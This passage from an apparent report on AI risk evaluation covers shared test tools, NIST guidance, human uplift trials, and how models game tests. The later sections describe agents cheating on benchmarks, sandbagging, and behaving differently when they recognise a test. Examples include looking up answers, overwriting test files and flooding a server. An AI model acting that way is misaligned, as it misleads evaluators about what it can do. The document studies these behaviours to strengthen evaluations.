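Inspect Evals is a separate collection of tests that run on Inspect. UK AISI created it in 2024 with Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit, and Canada's Vector Institute. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* listed cybersecurity, safeguards, coding, mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge among the collection's subjects. The collection had just over 70 evaluations in 2025, and UK AISI now offers more than 200 ready-made ones with Inspect.

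Outside contributors wrote much of the code, so the maintainers needed ways to catch mistakes. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive describe how they organised contributors into managed groups and introduced systematic checks for reproducibility. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* covers testing standards, version numbers and records of changes. Repairing a grader can change every score, so readers need version numbers to tell whether two results came from before or after the repair. According to the Inspect Evals instructions, the maintainers also have coding agents check proposed changes against a list of standards and write a summary.

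In May 2026 the maintainers of Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. According to the project's *About the Register*, authors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to it. Under Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, only contributors whom the maintainers have approved in advance can change the existing code. Others can report faults and upload logs that demonstrate them.

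The collection includes public tests of hacking skill, hazardous knowledge and willingness to help with crimes. A program or another model can grade most of these tasks, so the collection does not include laboratory trials with novices.

Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, does a similar job for companies with less programming experience. It has a web interface and combines benchmarks with automated attack prompts. It is better suited to testing for the everyday harms in IMDA's starter kit than to assessing biological weapons risks.

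### Shared results

Some projects run the tests themselves and publish the results, which saves other teams from repeating them. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (2025) to compare models, agent software and benchmarks together, since a change in any of them can change a score. Their software spreads the tests across hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts the time for a large evaluation from weeks to hours. They made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or just under $2 a run.

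They also published the logs and used a language model to help search them for odd behaviour. They found agents that had looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. A risk evaluator can borrow the software and the method, but the nine benchmarks cover coding, web navigation, science and customer service, so the scores are only indirect evidence about dangerous capabilities.

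MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, grades how chat systems respond to hazardous requests. Version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, has 24,000 prompts in 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. MLCommons keeps half the prompts secret. AI graders decide whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules, and the system gets one of five grades from Poor to Excellent. A system earns the middle grade, Good, if it breaks the rules about as often as a reference built from small open models.

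AILuminate covers weapons, but it measures propensity, not capability. A system could earn an "Excellent" grade by refusing every question about nerve agents, even if it could explain how to make them.

Results from different projects are hard to combine when teams report different details. Every Eval Ever, from a research alliance called the EvalEval Coalition, is a common file format for results, with a public collection that others can add to. Each file records the model, benchmark, evaluator, settings and score. With such files, readers in 2023 could have seen that LLaMA-65B's scores came from different programs. The format works for any kind of evaluation, including tests of dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't correct flaws in the tests themselves.

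### A common framework for dangerous capabilities

A regulator may find that one benchmark measures what a model knows about pathogens, another how often it refuses, and a third how harmful its answers are, each on different models. *FUSE*, a framework released in September 2026 by Jin, Zhang and colleagues at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, measures all three on the same models.

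FUSE assumes an attacker who knows some general science but has no expertise or laboratory, and who can use the model only through its commercial interface. FUSE first estimates the model's hazardous knowledge from multiple-choice questions, taking into account how hard each question proved to be. An AI red-teamer then tries to get past the model's safeguards over several turns of conversation. Finally, an AI grader scores how useful the model's answers would be to an attacker, counting only those in which the model complied.

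Jin and colleagues report the last score together with how often the model complies. As an invented example, suppose one model complies with 2% of dangerous requests and its answers average 80 out of 100, while another complies with 20% and its answers average 40. Over all requests, the first model averages 1.6 and the second 8, so the second looks more dangerous. But a single combined score would hide that a patient attacker who keeps asking until the model complies would do better with the first.

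They tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological dangers. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted dangerous requests, and the most resistant models did not give less useful answers when they did comply. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose in all four model families, while the usefulness of compliant answers stayed within an 8.6-point range. Some apparent refusals came from filters rather than the model. These filters silently blocked the exchange before any answer reached the user, at a rate as high as 78.6% for one model.

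The AI grader ranked answers in roughly the same order as three human experts, but on 100-point scales it scored resistance 23.8 points higher than they did and harm 18.4 points higher. It therefore made the safeguards look too strong and the answers too dangerous. Jin and colleagues use it only to rank models. A developer can't rely on these scores to tell whether its model has crossed a fixed threshold.

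FUSE comes closer than the other platforms to a shared test of dangerous capability, but it leaves out long tasks by autonomous agents, and its cyber version has covered only three models. Jin and colleagues share the software and scores but control access to the dangerous prompts. Another group can add a test for a new danger by writing a module with its own questions and scoring rules, while keeping the rest of the framework.

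### Written guidance

A team with good software can still pick the wrong benchmark or report a result badly. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) presents draft voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, for technical staff at developers, customers and outside testing firms. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. International guidance from July still cites the draft.

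The first part of the draft covers defining an objective and choosing benchmarks. The second covers running and debugging the evaluation, and the third covers statistics, sharing the details, and limiting claims to what the results support. Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistics in more detail. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, but thinks they may be particularly useful to organisations that are short of time, expertise or money.

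Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It argues that NIST should make reliability an objective in its own right. The hospital test shows why reliability matters for risk. Suppose one model always solves the same 12 of the 40 tasks and no others, while another has a 30% chance of solving each task. Both average 30%, but if an attacker makes five independent attempts at each task, the first model still solves 12 and the second can be expected to solve about 33 (40 × (1 − 0.7⁵)).

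Eighteen civil rights and public interest groups raised a different problem in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The Alliance describes applying the draft to models that recommend homes to buyers. It found that the highest-stakes decisions came at the start, in choosing what to measure, and that the draft had no explicit advice on testing for discrimination. A team could therefore follow every technical step and never check whether the model steers Black buyers away from certain districts.

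The July guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It builds on NIST's draft and is meant for outside testers who run existing benchmarks. It advises them to first write down why they are testing and what they want to measure, then survey the public benchmarks and discard any on which the leading models all score too high to tell apart. It then recommends testing a few items, reading the logs and fixing any problems before doing a full run.

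NAAIMES asks evaluators to keep the complete logs of the model and any AI grader, along with the model version, the company that hosted it and the exact version of the test code. The host matters because companies can serve the same model with different limits on text length or with less precise arithmetic, and a degraded copy can look less dangerous than the proper model. Evaluators can catch this by comparing their first results with published ones.

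The guidance does not cover building new tests or interpreting results. It also excludes agent tests, red-teaming, propensity tests and studies with people, although it refers readers to other documents for several of these. An evaluator assessing whether a model could help a criminal group attack a hospital will find advice on running a question set properly, but not on deciding whether the score justifies a release.

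NIST has started to fill one of these gaps. On 24 November 2026 it published NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which invites comments until 22 February on a draft about measuring uplift. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI.)

### What a three-person developer could run

A three-person company that has fine-tuned an open-weight model to find and repair faults in hospital software might worry that the training also made the model better at attacking such software, or more willing to. The company can install Inspect and run the same public tests on the original model and its own version. Comparing the results is more informative than a single score because it isolates what the training changed.

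| What they want to know | A public test in Inspect Evals | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the new version better at hacking? | Cybench, 40 hacking challenges | Whether it could break into a real hospital network |
| Does it know more about weapons? | WMDP, 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Whether a beginner could use the knowledge |
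| Is it more willing to help criminals? | AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks for agents | What it would do after someone removed its safeguards |
| Does it refuse harmless requests? | XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous | Whether it refuses what hospital programmers actually ask |

They would follow the NAAIMES advice and begin with about five items from each test, reading every log. They might find that their version fails the hacking tasks because it writes commands in a format the sandbox can't read, a problem they could fix in an afternoon. Running Cybench five times on each model would then take 400 runs and cost about $740 at the Princeton leaderboard's average cost, though hacking tasks may cost more or less than that.

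Suppose the original model solves 6 challenges in one of those runs and the new version solves 9. That difference could easily be chance, and the team needs the other runs to find out. Even if the rise is clear, the team has no agreed level at which to stop the release. The public challenges may also be in the model's training data.

The team's best use of the shared tools would probably be to build a test that nobody else can build for them. They know hospital software, so they could plant flaws in a copy of it and add the result to Inspect as a new dataset. They could reuse the existing agent, sandbox, grader and log, and spend their time on the tasks. They would still need someone who knows how attackers work, and the shared tools would not enable three programmers to run a biology trial.

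Some outside testing is open to them too. In July 2026, NIST started a programme that tests models on hidden data and accepts individuals as well as organisations. But MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that the first tasks are for models that handle images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. These tasks would not test whether the team's model can attack a hospital.

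### When everyone shares a fault

If many teams use the same program, a mistake in it can give them all the same wrong result. UK AISI's list of fixes to Inspect includes one for a fault that cut off long responses from Google's Gemini models at an output limit. A team that ran long tasks before the fix may have recorded unfinished answers as failures.

Errors in shared tasks cause similar problems. The Princeton researchers found wrong answer keys in τ-bench, a popular test of customer service agents. An agent that confidently solved one of these tasks was marked wrong, so it looked overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent's score for predicting its own success improved.

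Defenders of shared tools can reply that private programs have faults too, that fewer people look for them, and that once someone fixes a public tool, every user can install the fix. This is a good reply, but the MMLU dispute came to light only because several programs existed. If everyone had used the Harness, LLaMA-65B's 49% would have looked like a solid, reproducible result. It therefore seems worth running the same tasks in a second, independently written framework when scores are close to an alarm threshold.

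### What is easy to score

NAAIMES warns that automating evaluations can push evaluators towards tests a machine can mark. A program can check a secret string in a fraction of a second, but it can't determine whether an unskilled criminal would have understood the model's advice. If the string test is free and a study with people takes months, most teams will run the string test and may come to treat its result as a sufficient measure of the risk.

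DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions from Scale AI and NIST's AI centre. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's research lead says the team wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a language model. Scale found that models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best model about 67%. These scores are useful for judging what the models know about chemistry, but they don't measure how much a novice would gain, because the questions were given only to models.

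More human checking would help. NFHA went through the raw data from its housing test by hand and found invented facts and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed. NAAIMES likewise recommends comparing AI graders with human judgements on a representative sample. Neither measure turns a question set into an uplift study, though, and a public body that wants evidence about uplift will have to pay for people's time as well as software.

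### Keeping the tools working

Shared software needs constant repairs because companies change their models and interfaces, and the people who benefit rarely pay for the work. Many teams rely on Inspect Evals. Jay, its head of technology and standards, said in a forum comment that Arcadia Impact maintained it under contract to UK AISI, using remote contractors, and that a restructuring was under way. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals* is an appeal for donations to support the work. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, has since taken over.

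None of this shows that the quality of the tests has suffered. The move to a register should also reduce the maintainers' work. But it leaves authors to maintain each new test themselves, and an academic who has published the paper and changed jobs has little reason to keep the code running. Leaderboards also cost money to keep current, since one round of results costs $40,000 and developers release new models every few weeks.

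A test can also stop working even if nobody changes its code. NFHA found that its housing evaluation would break if the provider withdrew the AI model used as a grader. A replacement might be stricter or more lenient, so new scores would not be comparable with old ones. NFHA wants evaluators to have a written plan for this. For example, the maintainers of a shared test could have the old and new graders score the same saved answers while both are still available, and publish the difference.

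## Do test scores predict harm in the world?

The four views differ first on how much a test score reveals about harm. People who build and share benchmarks treat scores as early warnings that need few resources to produce. When virology scores jump, for example, a developer learns which danger to examine next, long before anyone could organise a study with volunteers. For this purpose, the score doesn't have to equal the size of the danger, as long as it rises when the danger rises and stays low while the danger is small.

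Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that uplift, measured with people, should be a core safety metric. They object that a benchmark shows what a model can produce, while harm depends on what somebody can do with the model that they couldn't already do with a search engine. Red-teaming has a similar gap, because testers usually stop once the model has produced something dangerous and never learn whether a user could have acted on it. Vaccaro and colleagues found only nine public evaluations of how much models help people with harmful tasks. AI developers ran eight of them, and only one released its data.

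### How an uplift trial works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model would help unskilled people find and exploit a flaw in hospital software. They start with the comparison group, which gets everything an attacker already has, such as search engines, manuals and videos. If that group had none of these, the researchers would credit the model with help that websites already offer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as a primary term because the word doesn't specify the study design, the quantity measured or the direction of the effect.

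Vaccaro and colleagues also want the model to attempt the task alone. If it does as well as people do with its help, they are probably just passing on its answers.

A computer then assigns the volunteers to groups at random. If they could choose, the most enthusiastic programmers might all pick the group with the model, and the researchers would be measuring enthusiasm instead of the model's effect. Everyone takes the same lesson in using AI models, usually before being assigned to a group. The lesson's length matters because someone with four hours' training represents a different kind of attacker from someone with two years' practice.

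The researchers choose and register the outcome in advance, for example "exploits the flaw within five days". Otherwise they could try ten outcomes and report only the one with the best result. The graders mark the work without knowing which volunteers had the model. The volunteers do know, because no one has found a placebo for a chatbot, and this may lead some of them to try harder or give up sooner.

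The trial also needs a safe substitute task that calls for similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first testing substitutes against other harmless tasks, and accepting one if its results explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks. That is a low bar, since it could leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. It also doesn't check whether results on a harmless task predict results on the dangerous one.

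### How many people it takes

Say that 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 15%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the trial's power). The number of people in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.01, or about 137. A slightly more exact formula gives 140, so the trial needs 280 people.

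Smaller effects take far more people to detect, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 435 people in each group. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for at least 95% power because they consider missing a real danger worse than a false alarm. That requirement raises the figure of 140 above to about 230. Of the earlier studies they list, one by OpenAI had 25 people per condition and one by RAND had 15 teams in total.

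They also propose reporting uplift as a ratio, the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it. The ratio is easy to read but doesn't show the starting rate, so readers need both rates. A rise from 1% to 5% is a ratio of 5 and a rise from 20% to 60% is a ratio of only 3, but among 1,000 attackers the first adds 40 successes and the second adds 400.

### Novices in a real laboratory

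*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the main techniques. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial but had no authority over its design.

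All participants took a four-hour course in using AI models. They were then randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous exchanges. Nobody taught the participants laboratory methods or gave them a protocol, so they had to work out what to do and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

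The five tasks together used harmless materials to imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Two coordinators who knew the group assignments collected the samples, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The table's rates for individual tasks are derived from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

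| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
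| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** | **0.79 (0.24 to 2.62)** |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though the difference for growing cells is close. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap on that task was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. The group with models also succeeded at it about six days sooner.

Models seem to have helped people get started. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and for 21 of those stages, a larger share of the model group than of the control group reached the stage. In an analysis they devised after the trial, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that a novice with a model was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as a novice without one, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with none.

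### What the null result can exclude

For the main outcome, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with models to 6.9 points better. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large effect for these people, tasks and models. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) had predicted completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, a 15-point rise that is well outside the interval.

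The trial can't rule out a doubling of the odds of success. Its planners had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group would finish, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial lost most of its statistical power. The researchers calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers who find no significant difference to also show that the effect falls within a limit set in advance. Their example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety is a fivefold increase. By that standard the trial is reassuring, because the upper end of its interval is 2.62. A regulator worried about a twofold increase would have to call the trial inconclusive.

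The setting also limits the result. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or join the steps into one project. A model might help more with those parts, or less. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate worst-case risk. To estimate that, supporters of worst-case testing would study skilled users rather than average undergraduates.

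The newest models in the trial came out in August 2025, and their developers have released several much stronger generations since. The null result is therefore a baseline for later trials, but weak evidence about any model on sale at the end of 2026.

### Why the written tests looked more alarming

In April 2025, Jasper Götting and colleagues released the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology experiments. The best model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities. Hong and colleagues used this test to help choose the models for their trial, where models of the same generation made no clear difference to laboratory work.

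Part of the contrast comes from how people read the score. Each question has several statements, and the person or model must pick out all the correct ones. Experts averaged about 22%, so a model can beat most of them and still get most of the questions wrong. The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which includes a newer model's results on the text-only questions, describes the test as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

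*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) helps locate the gap, because its novices used models from the same period but did all their work on a computer. Ten people from fields such as philosophy and English answered written questions, alternately with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific training and programming experience, did longer tasks.

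Models raised the novices' accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the experts' 22.2%. The written results come from only ten people, so the exact figures could change a good deal with another ten, but the gap is wide.

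So novices with mid-2025 models could often produce an expert's answer, and Hong's novices with similar models rarely finished an expert's work. What lies between the two is some mixture of these:

- Laboratory work takes skills that text conveys badly. Both of Hong's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.
- Experts write benchmark questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may fail to notice that an answer is wrong.
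- The models made mistakes that mattered. For the DNA task they often suggested wrong sequences and materials, so people with models sent in their first requests sooner but asked for the right materials no more often.
- Novices used the models poorly. Forty percent of Hong's model group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and in Zhang's study the models alone often beat the novices who were using them.

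Better user training might close the last of these gaps, though Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier users did better at growing cells. Neither trial can show whether the main cause is poor use of the models or a lack of hands-on skill. If it is poor use, the danger will grow as people get more practice, even if the models stay the same, whereas it will grow more slowly if the main cause is a lack of hands-on skill.

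On one long virology design task in Zhang's study, however, people scored lower with models (53%) than without them (58%). The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that finding it was the step where a model would have helped. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is only weak evidence about where uplift comes from.

### Later trials

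*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), published in July, reports a larger trial from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. The researchers asked 527 people with little relevant training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Nobody carried out any part of a plan. One group worked with an unreleased model from the start, a second had only the internet, and a third planned with the internet and then revised their plans with the model a day later. At least four experts graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model.

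The experts also judged whether the model's instructions were as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate.

| Kind of weapon | Instructions rated expert-level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological rows are the best evidence so far for Vaccaro's side. The model's instructions looked equally expert in both, but they clearly improved what people produced in only one. An evaluator who graded only the model's output would have missed this difference. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and reports that the model no longer exceeded its thresholds in a repeat test.

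The three negative findings are less reassuring than they look. Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was significant after a strict correction for multiple tests, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend lenient corrections in this field because strict ones could hide real risks. In the chemical group, the non-scientific side of the revised plans improved by an amount close to the threshold.

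A much smaller trial tested agents on a harmless task, rerunning the code behind published research. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that people working with an agent finished faster and recovered better from obstacles. In this case, a high benchmark score did coincide with real help, but the trial had five participants, all of whom co-wrote the paper.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed and suggests that uplift depends on what users already know. Experts in a neighbouring field may gain more than novices do, because a model can fill specific gaps in their knowledge. Hong's and Amazon's trials both excluded such experts.

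### A parallel from software

Test scores are easier to compare with practice in programming, because researchers can study the real task instead of a substitute. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix reported faults in open-source programs, and automated tests then check each fix. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 of these AI fixes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

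Maintainers are inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of those, and METR scaled the models' results to account for this. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated score. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

METR doesn't conclude that the models lacked the skill to satisfy a maintainer. The models got one attempt, whereas a human programmer would read the comments and try again, and better prompts might have solved many of the style problems. In an earlier and smaller comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks. METR read 15 of its solutions and found none that a project could accept unchanged. Four of the 15 had passed the tests and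 would have needed about 26 minutes of repairs each, on tasks that took people 1.3 hours on average. When a risk evaluator records a partial success like these as a failure, the model may still have done most of the work.

METR also ran a field trial with experienced developers working on their own projects, at a time when the best models could complete about half of the benchmark. Willison, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, quotes the surprising result that developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools.

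That result had changed by February 2026, when METR estimated that developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers the estimate was 4% less, and the interval again included no effect. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher for some people and tasks, because developers left out tasks they expected AI to speed up. Many also run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task is now a poor measure of their speed. Trials of dangerous skills could be skewed in a similar way if the most capable users refuse to work without a model.

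Asking people how much a model helps them can't replace a trial. In METR's May 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of the value AI added to their work, perhaps because they knew of the earlier gap between developers' perceived and measured speed. In Hong's laboratory, people with access to the models lost confidence in them, while those without access became more confident in them.

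The software results fit a modest defence of benchmarks. The scores greatly overstated how much useful work the models could do, but the maintainers' approval rate also rose over time, though probably more slowly. A developer could have used the scores to see that the skill was growing, but not to estimate how many real faults a model would fix. A benchmark can lose even that use over time. By February 2026 OpenAI had stopped recommending this one because of contamination, as *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains.

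### Asking experts to turn scores into probabilities

When no trial exists, researchers can describe a risk scenario to experts, show them what a model can do on a benchmark, and ask for the probability of harm with and without that ability. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters this way. The experts' median estimate for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed a model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

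Gupta and colleagues also asked experts for probabilities, but about people's plans rather than a model's scores. The average estimated chance that a plan would lead to the use of a weapon ranged from about 7% for biological plans to 23% for radiological ones. Experts could disagree widely about the same plan, and the researchers brought in another expert whenever two estimates differed by 30 percentage points or more.

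Disagreement that large can determine whether a release goes ahead. In the hospital scenario, management could accept at most a chance of about 0.33 of finding a flaw. Suppose three experts accept the same cyber score but put that chance at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The first would allow the release and the other two would stop it.

Such estimates are still better than unstated guesses, because someone can check them later. The forecasts for Hong's trial are among the few that have been checked, and they were too high for both groups and much too high for the effect of the models. This suggests treating a figure like 1.5% as informed opinion with an error that nobody has measured, though one case doesn't show that experts always overestimate.

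### What would settle it

Vaccaro and colleagues propose combining benchmarks with trials on people. Researchers would fit a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores and use it on each new model. They would run a trial only as an occasional check or when the prediction crosses a set level. If this worked, it would give defenders of benchmarks the cheap warning they want, based on evidence from people.

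The data for such a formula don't exist yet. Existing trials differ in their models, tasks, participants and outcomes, and with only a handful of trials and dozens of benchmarks, many formulas would fit equally well. The most useful next trial would vary only the model. Researchers could assign 560 people to four groups of 140, one with the internet alone and three with models whose virology scores are low, medium and high. If success rose with the scores, and did so again for other tasks, developers could reasonably rely on scores between trials. If the high-scoring model helped people no more than the low-scoring one, a high score on that test would be a poor reason for concern.

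The trial should also include trained users and people from neighbouring fields, since a relation found among novices may not hold for them. It would be expensive, as Hong's participants had about 24,000 hours of laboratory time between them. OpenAI also released GPT-5 before they had finished. Any trial that long will describe models that developers have already replaced, so its most lasting result would be the relation between scores and uplift, which evaluators could apply to the next model and test again.

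## Can a score be trusted when the model can game or recognise the test?

Evaluators who rely on scores assume that the model did the task they set, and did it much as it would outside the test. These assumptions can fail because, unlike most things people measure, a language model can do something like looking up the answer, noticing the test or underperforming on purpose, whether or not anything in it resembles an intention.

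A model takes a shortcut when it gets credit for a task without doing what the evaluator meant. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may or may not change its behaviour. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is when a model intentionally does worse on a test than it could. A model usually has to recognise a test before it can underperform on purpose, but recognising the test doesn't mean it will.

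| | Effect on a capability score | Effect on a propensity score |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Too high, unless the evaluator catches it | Looks too safe if the model satisfies the grader without behaving well; if the test is about cheating, the shortcut is the finding |
| Evaluation awareness | Either way, depending on what the model does with it | Usually looks too safe, because models tend to behave better when they recognise a test |
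| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | Looks too safe if the harmful act needs the skill that the model is holding back |

In a test of dangerous capability, a shortcut therefore tends to raise a false alarm, while sandbagging gives false reassurance.

### Faults in tasks and graders

Many shortcuts exist because of mistakes in the test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound agent test. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill the test is meant to measure. The hospital cyber test would lack task validity if the secret string sat in a file that any agent could open. Outcome validity means that the grader reports a success if and only if the agent solved the task. The hospital test would lack this if the grader accepted any long string.

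Zhu and colleagues drew on 17 widely used benchmarks to write a checklist, then applied it to ten. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. Experiments showed that some of the errors could be large.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | 38% of the requests are impossible, and the grader passes any agent that changes nothing | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
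| SWE-Lancer, programming | Agents can overwrite the files that test their work | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The test inputs vary in value but never in shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on web software | For one kind of attack, the grader looked for a command in a log without checking that it had run | Scores 32.5 points too high |
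| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | One leading agent's score 28 points too low |

On τ-bench, the agent that did nothing scored 38%, beating one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. That 38%, like the 100% for SWE-Lancer, is how much an agent could gain from the benchmark's fault, and ordinary models may have gained much less. Zhu and colleagues chose popular open-source benchmarks, so private risk evaluations could be better or worse.

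The OSWorld fault is the most worrying kind for a risk evaluation because it lowers the score. Designers following the checklist write a program that solves each task, which proves that a solution exists, and look for odd patterns in trial runs. Easy tasks that agents keep failing may be impossible, and there may be a shortcut if agents succeed only on hard tasks.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) shows the checklist in use on tests of whether agents can improve published scientific models. A separate agent computes each score, using code the tested agent didn't write and data it never sees. Another agent, which the researchers checked against human judgement, reviews every run for cheating. The researchers also found shortcuts in trial runs and closed them in the final design.

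### How often models use the loopholes

In late 2025, CAISI, the centre at NIST that tests AI models, searched its old test logs for cases of cheating. It distinguishes solution contamination, in which an agent finds information it would not have in the real situation, from grader gaming, in which the agent satisfies the grader without doing the task. Solution contamination happens during the test, so it can spoil even tasks written after the model's training ended.

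On the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, GPT-5 found an answer online and submitted it in three cases, and o3, an older OpenAI model, did so in one. On 498 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up how a later version of the software had fixed the fault. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, passed five tasks with code that would not have worked as a real repair. Several models also passed tasks in CAISI's version of CVE-Bench without exploiting the flaw specified in the task. GPT-4o, for example, flooded a server with random data until it stopped responding.

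Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of the benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. In one comparison, all 14 models tried to guess a secret string on at least one Cybench task, and none of the guesses worked.

CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a stated rule. This makes sense for measuring a skill, but it can hide a danger. GPT-4o, for example, took down a test server by flooding it with data instead of exploiting the intended flaw. If the same flood would take down a real hospital's server, it would be as dangerous to patients as exploiting the flaw. The evaluator could score the run as a failure to exploit the flaw and still report that the model took the server down.

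The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found more widespread attempts to cheat when it used an AI monitor to search its own cyber tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. The monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower limits. It saw no clear link between capability and attempts to cheat, and thinks training methods matter a good deal.

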